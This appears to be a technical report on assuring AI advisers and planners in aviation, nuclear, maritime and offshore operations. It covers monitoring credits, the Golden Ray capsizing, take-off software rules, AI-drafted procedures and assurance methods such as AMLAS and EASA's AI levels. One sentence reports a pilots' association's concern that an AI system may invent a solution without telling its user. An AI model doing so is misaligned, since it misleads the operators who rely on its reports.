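EASA's guidance groups machine learning alerts with those from other methods that model normal behaviour and flag departures from it. These alerts must pass the same demonstration as a conventional threshold to count towards a credit. Otherwise they are supplementary, and staff may not rely on them even when deciding how to respond to a conventional alert. An unproven model therefore cannot justify dismissing a warning, as the analysts at Marshall dismissed the leak alarms.

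A learned model will probably need more evidence than a threshold does. EASA based its suggested numbers of tests on the assumption that the applicant's processing technique has a track record. Meissner and colleagues add requirements from EASA's work on AI. The developer should show that the model performs acceptably on data it has not seen, that small changes to the training data do not substantially alter it, and that it tolerates noise and adverse conditions. These tests can reveal a fragile model, but they cannot supply examples of a fault that nobody has recorded.

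Guidance for other aircraft is less detailed. FAA's *AC 43-218* (2025) covers aircraft with onboard health management systems that are "certified for credit". Meissner and colleagues reviewed an earlier version and found that it lists the subjects to address but leaves the details to the design approval holder. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* provides a checklist and examples of approved credits but does not prescribe levels of software assurance. Meissner and colleagues conclude that no complete framework exists and propose their own, which still needs testing on real cases.

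### Calibration credit in nuclear plants

US nuclear plants take a similar approach to pressure transmitters, which convert pressure into an electrical signal for displays and trips. Technicians traditionally calibrate them at each refuelling, every 18 to 24 months, and find most still accurate. Online monitoring compares their readings while the reactor runs. If three transmitters read 150, 151 and 150 bar and a fourth reads 155, the fourth has probably drifted and needs calibration, while the others can wait.

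In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted this approach in principle when it reviewed a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Its conditions required plants to account for the uncertainty of the monitoring when setting trip limits, and to calibrate at least one transmitter in each redundant group at every refuelling, in rotation. With four transmitters and two years between refuellings, each one would go eight years between calibrations.

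The rotation addresses the main weakness of the comparison. If all four transmitters drift upwards by 3 bar together, they still agree, so the software will not flag any of them. A technician with a separate reference instrument will find the error in the first one checked. The conditions therefore keep some independent detection while removing most of the work.

Even months of data from steady running would not reveal that a transmitter is accurate at the normal pressure but wrong near the limit where the trip should act. In 2021 the Commission approved a newer method, from the company Analysis and Measurement Services, which also uses readings from start-up and shutdown, when the pressure covers more of the range. A plant still needs a change to its own licence before it can replace scheduled calibrations with such a method.

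Simple averaging of redundant transmitters is easy to check by hand. A learned model can use other instruments, such as temperature and flow sensors, to estimate what a transmitter should read, which is useful where there are no duplicates. But if the training data came from a transmitter that had already drifted, the model will treat the wrong reading as correct. One faulty input can also distort its estimates for several healthy instruments. The applicant would have to show how large a drift the model can miss and allow for it in the trip limit. The rotating calibrations would matter even more, since they would test the model as well as the transmitters.

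### Whether extra time makes the advice safer

Maintenance advice arguably needs less assurance than urgent advice. A planner can order an oil sample to check a warning that a bearing is failing, or replace the bearing early at modest cost if they doubt advice that it is healthy. EASA's guidance is consistent with this. EASA considers it very difficult to show that vibration monitoring is reliable enough to make a pilot land immediately, but it accepts monitoring that staff review on the ground.

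Monitoring should also be compared with real inspections, not perfect ones. Meissner and colleagues cite an experiment in which inspectors found about 70% of small dents on dirty, poorly lit surfaces and up to 96% of larger dents on clean, well-lit ones. Monitoring that detects 90% of faults every day could well be better than an inspector who detects 80% once a year.

Having time to check a recommendation only helps if somebody uses it, however. A planner who receives 300 recommendations a month will not order 300 oil samples, and people are unlikely to question a tool that reports no problems. Slow feedback can also make a bad decision look like a good one. Suppose a company moves 200 shutdown valves, all tested this month, from yearly to three-yearly tests, and its monitoring detects none of the failures. About five valves will fail over the three years. No valves will be tested in the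 first two years, so the records will show no failed tests, and managers may conclude that the change was a success. Meissner and colleagues call this a basic difficulty in validation: engineers want to justify a longer interval without waiting for it to pass.

The argument from extra time is therefore strong for advice about one machine that somebody can open and inspect, but weak for advice to lengthen a maintenance interval, because no single inspection can show that the new interval is safe.

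A company can shorten the wait by staggering the tests, doing a third of the valves each year. It can also keep some valves on the old interval for comparison, but at the assumed failure rate, 50 valves would produce only one failure in a little over two years. Sharing results would help much more. If 18 companies each kept 50 comparable valves on yearly tests, they would collect 900 device-years in one year. Until somebody has that evidence, or understands the failures as well as EASA expects for a helicopter gear, the sensible use of such monitoring is to add tests rather than postpone them.

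## Assuring plans for operations

A plan is a set of linked decisions, and its safety depends on the order of the steps, the people and equipment available, and assumptions about the state of the plant when each step begins. For example, an engineer can tell from a shutdown valve's own record whether it is due for a test, but to judge whether Tuesday is a safe day for the test, the engineer also has to know what other work will be under way that day.

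### Two safe jobs that are dangerous together

Suppose a technician on an oil platform needs to isolate a gas detector for two hours to recalibrate it. The permit, the written authorisation for the job, allows this because nothing nearby could ignite a leak. On the same morning, a welder has a permit to weld a handrail 5 metres away, granted because the area is free of gas and the detector will raise an alarm if this changes. Each permit is reasonable on its own, but if both jobs go ahead at once, a small leak could reach the welder before anybody knows about it.

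A supervisor who reviews the permits one at a time can approve both without noticing the conflict. Finding it requires comparing permits, and a day with 40 jobs has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Software can check them all in seconds, which is a good reason to use it for planning, provided it has some way to identify incompatible jobs.

Doing the jobs in sequence can remove the hazard. The technician could calibrate the detector from 8 to 10, and the welder could start at 11. But if a spare part arrives late and the calibration runs until 1, the plan the supervisor approved becomes dangerous even though it is unchanged, because welding would start during the calibration. Jobs that share resources can also conflict. Two welding jobs may each be safe with a fire watch, a person who stands by with an extinguisher, but they can't safely run at the same time if the platform has only one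 fire watch on shift.

### The capsizing of the Golden Ray

Ships' officers have used software for decades to check that a planned load of cargo, fuel and ballast (seawater carried in tanks for weight, mostly low in the hull) will leave the ship stable. These programs don't use machine learning, but they show how a plan can fail even when the calculation is sound.

Early on 8 September 2019, the car carrier Golden Ray left Brunswick, Georgia, carrying 4,161 vehicles. During a right turn in the channel, it heeled to about 60° in less than a minute and capsized. All 24 people on board survived, though four engineers were trapped for nearly 40 hours. The ship and cargo losses came to about $200 million.

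According to NTSB's *Capsizing of Roll-on/Roll-off Vehicle Carrier Golden Ray* (2021), the probable cause of the capsizing was that the chief officer entered the wrong ballast quantities in LOADCOM, the ship's stability program. The chief officer reported a metacentric height (a measure of how strongly a ship rights itself) of 2.45 metres, but the US Coast Guard later calculated it as about 1.76 metres.

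The trouble probably began two ports earlier. After leaving Freeport, Texas, the ship took on about 1,500 tonnes of ballast, then discharged it before Jacksonville, Florida, to meet that port's limit on how deep a ship may sit in the water. In Brunswick, stevedores replaced 265 smaller cars with 359 sport utility vehicles, some of them on high decks. The Coast Guard found that with 1,492 tonnes more ballast, the ship would have met international stability standards. Discharging the ballast made sense for Jacksonville, and the new cargo would have been acceptable with the ballast still on board, but as with the two permits, the combination was dangerous.

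The NTSB had to infer the entry error, because salt water had ruined the computer. It reasoned that the chief officer had just dealt with the cargo and probably entered it correctly, which left ballast as the only other large quantity. The company that chartered the ship then entered reconstructed data in the same program, LOADCOM, on a sister ship. The program gave 1.8 metres and marked three stability requirements "Not OK", so it would apparently have given the right warning if the data had been entered correctly.

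The crew and the company had several other chances to catch the mistake:

- LOADCOM could read the tank levels automatically, but the chief officer typed them in.
- Nobody else on board knew how to use the program, and neither the master nor the company verified the result.
- Even the wrong figure of 2.45 metres was below 2.54 metres, the minimum that the Coast Guard later derived from the ship's stability booklet.
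- The ship had a system that could measure its stability directly, by moving ballast to tilt the hull by up to 1°. The crew did not use it before departure.

The chief officer also worked from estimated vehicle weights, because the final load plan normally arrived after departure. That night it arrived at 2:59 a.m., more than an hour after the ship had capsized. The estimates were close, so they did not cause the accident, but the crew had sailed before anyone confirmed them. The ship had also fallen short of the stability standards on its two previous voyages, but both had ended safely, so the crew had no obvious reason to doubt the calculations.

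### How authorities approve stability computers

A stability program needs approval for the particular ship that will use it. *Guidelines for the approval of stability instruments* (2007), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, sets out how closely the program's results must match the ship's approved stability data or those of an independent program. For metacentric height, the tolerance is 1%, with a maximum of 5 centimetres. The Golden Ray's reported figure was wrong by about 69 centimetres. A program could pass this test and still produce such an error from incorrect input, because the test gives both programs the same input.

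Classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, add rules about how software is used. Polish Register of Shipping's *Computer Software for Onboard Stability Calculations* (2021) requires a clear warning, on screen and on paper, if the loading breaks a limit. The software may supplement the approved stability information but not replace it, and its output must be easy to compare with that information. The software's approval lapses if a shipyard alters the ship's internal arrangement. The rules cover programs with manual entry, but for programs that take sensor readings they cover only offline use, so approval is not evidence that a live feed from the tanks is correct.

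The rules are stricter for passenger ships that have to return to port after flooding. These ships should have access to at least two independent stability computers, on board or ashore, and at least two crew members who can operate the system and interpret its output. If a sensor seems faulty, the crew can enter the value by hand, and the screen must show that they did. The Golden Ray was a cargo ship, and only one person on board could use its stability program.

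An amendment to the international convention on safety at sea, in force since January 2020, requires the master of a cargo ship to determine its stability before departure. This makes the master clearly responsible, but a master who relies on the same wrong ballast figure will still get the ship's stability wrong.

### How authorities approve take-off software

Before each flight, pilots work out take-off speeds and engine thrust from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Many do this on an electronic flight bag, usually a tablet computer. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) gives detailed guidance in *AMC5 SPA.EFB.100(b)(3) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)*. The software may interpolate between published values for the aircraft but should not extrapolate beyond them, and it should give the same results for the same inputs. Airlines should compare its results with the flight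 manual across the aircraft's operating range, including the extremes.

The guidance also covers the people using the software. Testing should show that crews can detect calculation errors using the proposed procedures. The screen should let pilots distinguish their own entries from default values and see every critical assumption, such as whether the calculation counts on reverse thrust. Each pilot then makes the calculation independently, and the crew formally cross-check the two results. They also check for gross errors, using a rule of thumb or another source on the aircraft. North Macedonia CAA's *EFB approval checklist* (2026) includes the same three checks.

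Checks can easily lose their independence in practice. The British air accident investigator (AAIB, 2017) describes an airline whose crews cross-checked each stage of data entry on a single device. The aircraft's manufacturer had since recommended that each pilot calculate separately. A pilot who watches a colleague type can catch a typing error, but a separate calculation gives a second chance to catch a misread runway or a forgotten setting. Neither method will catch a wrong weight that both pilots take from the same document.

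These rules are among the most thorough for any planning tool, but they don't prevent every mistake. EASA's *Conduct of Accuracy Tests for Type B Electronic Flight Bag Application* (2024) warns that airlines' accuracy tests are not always adequate, especially where certified software has replaced the paper charts that testers used for comparison. Data entry is a larger problem, and EASA lists wrong weights among the most common errors. EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) records that incidents and accidents continued even after the agency issued a safety bulletin in 2016, updated it in 2021 and promoted better crew practices.

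### What a learned planner would add

The table compares what the two regimes check and how a learned or language-model planner would complicate each check.

| What is checked | Stability computer | Take-off software | Added difficulty with a learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Agreement with approved data or an independent program, ship by ship | Agreement with the flight manual across the operating range | There is often no reference plan to compare with |
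| Data entry | Warnings if the result breaks a limit, but little on whether entries are true | Whether crews can detect errors | The model may choose its own inputs from documents |
| Crew procedure | The master must determine stability before departure | Two independent calculations, a cross-check and a gross-error check | Two people who consult the same model are not independent |

The rule against extrapolation would be particularly hard to apply. A take-off program can reject a runway temperature outside its published tables, but a neural network will usually produce a plan for any input, and nobody has published a table showing the limits of its training data. Even a language model that always gives the same answer to the same request may produce a different plan if a user words the request for the same lift slightly differently.

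Language models also change how data enters a plan. A model planning a lift might take the weight of a pump from a drawing made before a heavier pump replaced it. Nobody would have typed anything wrong, so checking typed entries would not catch the mistake. The planning tool would have to list every input with its source and date, and somebody would have to check at least the critical ones against the equipment itself.

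### AI assistants in US nuclear plants

Nuclear plants use language models mainly to find information. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for commercial plants that belong to the industry organisations involved in its development. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants. One answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches accounts of past events at nuclear plants by meaning as well as keyword, and lets the user ask follow-up questions. A third, for troubleshooting, is in development.

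Plants piloted the assistants for six months. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Atomic Canyon says the launch moves AI in nuclear power into "everyday operational use", while a Constellation executive spoke more cautiously of "exploring" how such tools could help employees. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of data from the US nuclear regulator. This should help the models recognise the industry's terms and abbreviations, but the number of pages does not measure how often the assistant misses a relevant record.

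World Nuclear News gives no accuracy figure, no rule for reviewing answers and no list of excluded uses, so a plant needs to work these out itself. It could collect old questions whose relevant records its engineers already know, and count how many of those records the assistant finds. Even if the assistant found 190 out of 200, or 95%, the ten it missed might include the only account of a rare and dangerous failure. An engineer reading a fluent summary of the other records would have no obvious sign that one was missing.

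A sensible review rule would require engineers to open the original document, confirm it is the current revision and check that it applies to their plant. The plant could then bar engineers from basing a safety decision on an AI-written answer. The cyber security agencies' guidance on operational technology already advises against using language models for such decisions. The troubleshooting assistant would need a stricter rule, because suggesting what to do about a fault is closer to planning than to search.

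### Procedures drafted by AI

Atomic Canyon also sells a version of its platform that connects to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. With a language model, a system that finds procedures could easily be extended to draft them, and a procedure is a plan in which the order of the steps matters.

To replace the seal on a pump that carries hot oil, a crew stops the pump, locks off its power, closes the valves on both sides, drains the casing, confirms that the pressure is zero and then opens the casing. A draft procedure could contain all these steps but place the pressure check after the crew opens the casing. It could also leave out a third pipe, which the plant connected last year and the older drawings do not show. An editor reading for clear and accurate sentences could miss both errors.

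Per-step accuracy can also make a tool look better than it is. If a model gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, a 50-step procedure will be entirely correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so roughly two procedures in five would contain at least one error. Most of these errors might be harmless, but a company should measure how many complete procedures contain a dangerous error or omission.

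Before a procedure is first used, somebody should walk through it at the equipment, pointing to each valve and instrument without carrying out the steps. This would probably reveal a pipe missing from the procedure, but it might not reveal steps in the wrong order, since the equipment would still match the procedure. To check the order, a reviewer has to work out the plant's state after each step and whether the next step is safe in that state.

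### Safeguards for checking plans

#### A separate checker for hard limits

A company can write its firmest rules into a separate program that blocks any plan violating them. For the platform, one rule might forbid welding within 15 metres of an isolated gas detector. The program would apply the rule to every pair of jobs, however good the reason for combining them. Because people wrote the rule, an assessor can read and test it.

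The checker cannot find a hazard that no rule covers. It also depends on correct data, as LOADCOM did. If the detector has failed unnoticed, no permit will show it as isolated and the checker will allow the welding. Plans written in ordinary language add another weakness because they have to be translated into entries the checker can read. If a language model does the translation and omits the isolation, the checker will approve a safer plan than the one the crew follows.

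#### Recalculation by a different method

Markussen and colleagues list a second tool that works differently, such as a simulation without AI, among their preventive barriers. It can expose an error in the planner's model, but not one in information that both tools share. A second stability program would have matched LOADCOM's result if the chief officer had entered the same ballast figures in both. Tilting the ship would probably have exposed the error in those figures, because the result depends on the weight actually on board.

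Recalculation works better for checking quantities such as weights and pressures than for checking whole plans. Two programs may propose different crane routes that are equally safe, so a disagreement does not show that either is wrong. A more useful check would be for the second program to simulate the first one's route and look for collisions or loads passing over live pipework.

#### Stated assumptions with triggers for replanning

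A plan is easier to supervise if it lists the assumptions it depends on and what the crew should do if one of them fails.

| Assumption | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The gas detector is back in service by 11 | Still isolated at 10:45 | Welding does not start |
| The fire watch stays with the welder | Called to another job | Welding stops |
| The pipework under the crane's route is depressurised | The gauge shows pressure | The lift waits |

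There is a precedent in take-off software, which UK CAA guidance says should delete its results if a pilot changes an entry or if it has been idle so long that the data are probably out of date. The airline that the AAIB describes required its crews to re-enter all the data after any change. A similar rule on the Golden Ray would have required a new stability check, with new tank readings, when the crew discharged the ballast.

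Triggers do not help with assumptions that nobody has recognised. The welder's supervisor may never have thought of the detector as part of the welding job. Every revised plan also needs the same checks as the original. Software that reschedules the platform's work every ten minutes could easily produce plans faster than people can review them, so a company should let it replan only at points where the work can safely wait.

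#### Review by people who did not write the plan

A fresh reviewer can notice hazards that no rule covers, such as scaffolding that blocks a welder's escape route. An engineer who prompted the model and edited its draft should count as an author, not as the independent reviewer. Reviewers need the inputs as well as the result. The Golden Ray's chief officer gave the master a metacentric height and said it was acceptable, but the master did not have the inputs needed to check it.

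Reviewers may accept a convincing plan too readily, as people do with other automated advice. They may also share the author's mistaken beliefs. If everybody on the platform thinks a pipe is empty, adding another reviewer from the same crew is unlikely to help. Someone from outside may question the belief but may not know the site well enough to recognise other hazards.

#### Checking the plant itself

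A plan can pass all of these checks and still be based on wrong information about the plant. The welder can guard against this by testing for gas before and during the work with a portable detector that does not depend on the permit system or the planning software.

EASA's *NPA 2025-01 (B)* (2025) proposes a comparable check for some large aircraft. An on-board system would have to alert pilots to unsafe take-offs caused by wrong entries or a wrong starting position and, on certain larger aircraft, detect insufficient performance during the take-off run. Monitoring during the run could catch a wrong weight that both pilots had copied from the same document, but they might have only seconds to respond. RTCA's *SC 244 WG 129 Plenary Meeting Minutes Meeting 6* (2025), from a group working on a standard for these systems, records the view that crews using them should still have to validate their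 data before take-off.

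## General methods proposed for assuring AI advice

Ships' stability computers and pilots' take-off software have their own approval rules, but AI advisers for gas compressors do not, so a company that installs one must adapt a general method. Suppose the compressor is on an offshore platform, and at the start of each shift the adviser recommends how fast to run it and how much gas to put through it. Bad settings could damage the seals around the shaft, which keep high-pressure gas from escaping. A trip system with its own sensors stops the compressor if it vibrates too much or gas starts to leak past the seals.

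### Qualifying the adviser and the plant around it

Havtil's guidelines name DNV-RP-A203 as one way to meet the legal duty to qualify new technology. The procedure has six steps:

1. State what the technology must do, and in what conditions.
2. Divide it into parts and rate how new each part is.
3. Identify how the new parts could fail.
4. Plan tests and analyses of those failures.
5. Carry out the plan.
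6. Compare the results with the requirements from step 1, and change the design if they fall short.

The compressor's sensors are familiar, so the company would spend most of its effort on the learned model and the screen. This saves effort, but the procedure suits hardware better than software. Engineers know how to test a shaft for bending, cracking and corrosion, but a learned model can recommend a wrong speed for any of countless combinations of readings, so step 3 has no clear stopping point.

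The procedure also concentrates on the technology, but Markussen and colleagues note that an AI adviser can change which barriers the plant needs. The operator's decision is easy to leave out, because the company will test it only if the requirements in step 1 include it.

Safety 4.0 was a joint project on new subsea technology involving four oil companies, three suppliers, two universities and DNV. DNV used the results in its practice for AI, RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). The practice describes how to set requirements for a particular case and then build up knowledge of the system until there is good reason to believe it meets them.

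Hafver (2025), in a DNV presentation, proposes a remedy for each difficulty in assuring AI-enabled systems. Because these systems are complex, the assessor examines the whole system, not just the model. Because they change, the evidence needs frequent updating. The assessor treats gaps in knowledge as part of the risk. Where several companies share responsibility, they divide the assurance into modules. Modules would help on the compressor, where the supplier knows the training data and the platform's engineers know the gas.

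Examining the whole system should bring the operator's decision into the assessment. But each company sets its own requirements, so it must still decide how many dangerous recommendations its operators may miss. RP-0671 is also broad: according to Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, it covers ethical principles such as justice and autonomy, which matter more in hospitals than in industrial operations.

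### Building evidence for a learned model

The University of York's method is much more specific about the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process that runs alongside development. The table applies its six stages to the compressor, with illustrative evidence.

| Stage | What the developer does | Evidence for the compressor adviser |
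|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model | A requirement that recommended settings must not overheat the seals |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Predicted seal temperature within 5 °C of the measured value in 99% of cases, even with a noisy sensor |
| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks separate data for development and verification | Records of start-ups, low flow and hot days as well as steady running |
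| 4. Model learning | Trains and compares models | A log of the models tried and the reasons for the choice |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the finished model on data kept back from its developers | Results for each operating condition instead of one average |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrates the model and tests it within the whole system | Tests in the control room, including with a failed sensor |

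The process produces 34 items of evidence, along with standard patterns for arranging them into an argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows that a developer can complete all six stages, using a component that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake automatically. But because the car brakes by itself, the example doesn't cover whether a person would believe a warning.

AMLAS also leaves the human decision largely to others, because it takes the system's safety requirements as its starting point. If the platform's engineers have assumed that operators catch nine in ten bad recommendations, the model's developers could complete every stage without testing that assumption. The method is limited to models trained in advance on labelled examples, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS's safety requirements always concern performance and robustness.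 AMLAS would suit a model that predicts seal temperature but not a language model that drafts procedures. A company could sensibly use AMLAS for the model and RP-0671 for everything around it.

### Matching the effort to the AI's role

EASA's approach starts from the relationship between the AI and the person. EASA (2026) describes four levels of this relationship, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions. The industrial examples in the table are illustrative.

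| Level | Role of the AI | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | A monthly summary of energy use |
| 1A | Assists a person, for instance with information | A display of estimated seal wear |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | A recommended compressor speed |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates (2A) or collaborates (2B) with a person, and decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Software that changes the speed while an operator supervises |
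| 3A and 3B | Decides and acts with little or no human involvement; people can override it at 3A but not at 3B | Software that runs the compressor on an unstaffed platform |

Most AI advisers and planners in industry would be at Level 1B. If a maintenance tool's proposed dates enter the calendar unless somebody objects, the tool is closer to Level 2, because the software makes the decision and a person supervises. A company can therefore raise a tool's level by changing a work procedure.

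Under EASA's approach, an applicant describes the AI's intended function and operating conditions, classifies it, assesses the risk and then meets objectives for the data and model, transparency, human factors and ethics. Some objectives apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this for the ethics objectives, which include the risk that people lose skills. The amount of evidence EASA wants also depends on how severe a failure would be, so a lifting planner with little authority would still face scrutiny, which it could avoid under ISO/IEC's usage levels.

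Of the general methods, EASA's treats the human decision most seriously. EASA states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also proposes that software tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output, and that qualification should otherwise match the risk. This is a good rule for industry too, provided companies take "fully" literally and don't count it as verification when an operator glances at a recommended speed and finds it plausible.

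#### The status of EASA's rule proposal

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

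In June 2026, EASA released a draft extension of its non-binding guidance and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules). EASA (2026) calls it the last such paper in its current plan.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance should meet the same standards as any other aviation system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses. Applied to industry, that view would rule out most neural networks, even where a reliable trip protects against bad advice. The association is also concerned that an AI system at the limits of its intended conditions may invent a solution without telling the user, which is a harder concern to answer.

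### Starting from the accident

Ringstad and colleagues begin with the major accident that a company wants to prevent, whereas the methods described so far begin with the AI. They argue that current approaches tend to be either too simple, testing a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions, or too comprehensive to apply in practice. They describe the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, as a matrix with hundreds of entries. They also find that many approaches rely too heavily on people as the last barrier.

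Ringstad and colleagues instead propose adding the AI to a plant's existing bow-tie diagram. Engineers ask how the AI affects each barrier, then look for technical problems such as drift, interaction problems such as over-reliance, and organisational problems such as unclear responsibility or no budget for maintaining the model. The evidence comes from the barriers on that installation, and the diagram includes the operator's safety-critical tasks from the start. Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that the practical tools still need work.

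*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts existing risk assessment methods to AI. Chambers is a scientist at HSE, but the presentation does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. One of the methods is HAZOP, in which a team examines a process part by part, using guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to imagine what could go wrong. Chambers adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For a model of a compressor, "drift" might lead the team to ask what happens if the seals wear and the model is still based on new ones.

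Chambers also scores failures of a self-driving factory vehicle by multiplying their severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Failure to interpret the surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. A malicious attack on the sensors scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, the lowest score of the four failures in the example, although the attack is the most severe. A company concerned with major accidents should therefore not rank hazards by this score alone.

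The example also includes a layer of protection analysis. Drift in the vehicle's navigation threatens a collision 0.1 times a year, and four barriers follow: the vehicle's own anomaly detection, an operator's remote override, a separate collision-avoidance system and an emergency stop button. In that order, the calculation is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 collisions a year

This is ten times better than the target of 0.00001. But the override and the button both need a person to notice the danger. If the same person must do so for both, and the analysis counts that person only once, the result rises to 0.00001, which only just meets the target. Chambers notes that the anomaly detection and the navigation may also fail together if both were trained on similar data. Without credit for the anomaly detection, the result is 0.0001, ten times the target. The worksheet has a column for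 assessing independence, but its contents do not affect the total. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot assume AI-related barriers are independent.

### Showing uncertainty and declining to advise

An adviser can help its user by showing how uncertain its predictions are. Suppose the compressor adviser predicts that its recommended speed will bring the seals to 140 °C. Engineers can turn this into a range by taking 99 past cases that the model did not train on and sorting its errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 5 °C, a range of 135 to 145 °C should contain the true temperature at least 90% of the time. This technique, called conformal prediction, relies on future cases resembling the past ones.

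The 90% is also an average over all operating conditions. Suppose the compressor runs normally 95% of the time and at low flow the other 5%. If the ranges contain the true temperature in 94% of normal cases but only 14% of low-flow cases, the overall figure is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14, or 90%. The ranges would pass the test even though they are usually wrong at low flow. Engineers should check the ranges separately in the conditions where a mistake is most dangerous. The operator also needs a rule for using the range, such as rejecting any setting whose predicted range extends above the seals' temperature limit.

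In some conditions the adviser should make no recommendation. IET considers it critical that people use an AI system only in validated environments and contexts. The simplest check for unfamiliar conditions compares each reading with the lowest and highest values in the training data, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of readings that are each within range. For example, the data may include inlet pressures from 20 to 40 bar and speeds from 6,000 to 10,000 revolutions a minute, but no case of low pressure at high speed. A better check measures how far the current combination is from the nearest ones in the training data.

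The company has to choose how readily the adviser declines to make a recommendation. An adviser that declines on one shift in three saves less money but keeps the operators in practice, whereas with one that declines once a year, they have to take over in unusual conditions after months of following its advice. When the adviser declines, the screen should show a clear message that there is no valid recommendation, along with a fallback such as the manufacturer's standard settings, because an operator could easily take a blank field to mean that no change is needed.

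### Monitoring after deployment

The conditions under which a company validated an AI system may change within months. DNV has warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate for an AI-enabled system, whereas its conventional certificates normally last three to five years. This is an exaggeration for a frozen model, because new data do not change it, but new data can show that the machine no longer operates under the conditions covered by the model's training data.

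*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) recommends attaching a measurement to each safety claim and checking it in service. If the compressor adviser's predicted ranges contain the true temperature 90% of the time, about 20 of every 200 should miss. If the predictions are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4, so 34 misses would be a clear warning. Predictions made a minute apart are not independent, so engineers should use predictions from different shifts.

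Measurements like this reveal problems much sooner than accident records do, but some are ambiguous. If operators reject 5% of recommendations in the first month and none in the sixth, the advice may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. The adviser also affects its own data. Once operators always follow it, the compressor runs in a narrower range of conditions, and engineers learn less about what happens outside that range.

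Markussen and colleagues list continuous learning as one way to keep a model up to date. EASA's proposal would not allow this in certified systems. EASA expects developers to train models outside operations and introduce each new version through a documented change. This approach is better for hazardous operations because a model that keeps changing has no fixed version to test.

### Testing after an update

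Regression testing compares a new version's answers with the old version's. This is unreliable for an AI adviser whose output varies even when the input is the same, because the update may not be the cause of a changed answer, and an identical answer may be a coincidence.

Retraining complicates testing even when a model's output is perfectly repeatable. A retrained compressor model might recommend slightly different speeds than the previous version in 400 of 500 test cases. The developers wanted the model to change, so these differences are not necessarily faults, and an engineer has to decide which ones matter.

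When a system can give different answers to the same case, testers can run each case many times and estimate how often the answer is dangerous. If it is never dangerous in 299 runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Comparing versions takes more runs. If the old version gives 2 dangerous answers in 300 runs and the new one gives 8, the difference could still be due to chance, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

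Testers can run each case many times instead of comparing one old answer with one new answer. They still need a wide range of test cases, because 299 runs of each of 500 cases cover only 500 situations. Repeated runs also do not show which answers are dangerous. Fixed limits, like those in the plan checkers, can identify some of these, but an engineer has to judge the rest. If a model's output is repeatable, running the same case again adds nothing, and testers learn more by changing the inputs slightly.

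Developers can often remove the variation between runs by fixing the random numbers the software uses. This makes comparisons between versions exact, but the results apply in service only if the company uses the same setting there. The company should also run the new version for a few weeks without showing its output to operators, examine where it disagrees with the old version, and keep the old version ready to restore. If a supplier hosts the model and can change it without notice, the company can do none of this, so its contract should fix the version.

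### An assurance case for the compressor adviser

An assurance case brings this evidence together. It consists of a top claim, the argument and evidence that support it, and the assumptions it depends on. Adler and Klaes prefer assurance cases to extending the tables in safety standards that prescribe development measures for each safety integrity level (SIL). They point out that typical classification models are wrong in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases, while a SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands.

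They would first ask whether conventional software could do the job. The compressor manufacturer's performance curves might give nearly as good advice and would be much easier to check. If the learned model saves enough energy to justify the extra work of checking it, the top claim could be that, within its validated range, the adviser causes a major gas release no more than once in 10,000 years.

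| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the records cover the conditions this compressor will meet | A chart of operating conditions against available records; sensor calibrations | Few records show badly worn seals, because crews replace them early |
| **Model:** it gives dangerous advice no more than once in ten years | Tests on unseen data, simulations, and a trial out of the operators' sight | No affordable test can confirm so low a rate |
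| **Interface:** operators can see the advice, its uncertainty and any missing data | Trials in which testers freeze or disconnect sensors | A sensor that has drifted to a believable value looks normal |
| **User:** operators reject at least nine in ten dangerous recommendations | A separate temperature gauge, and 29 planted errors that operators all caught | Operators may check less carefully after months of good advice |
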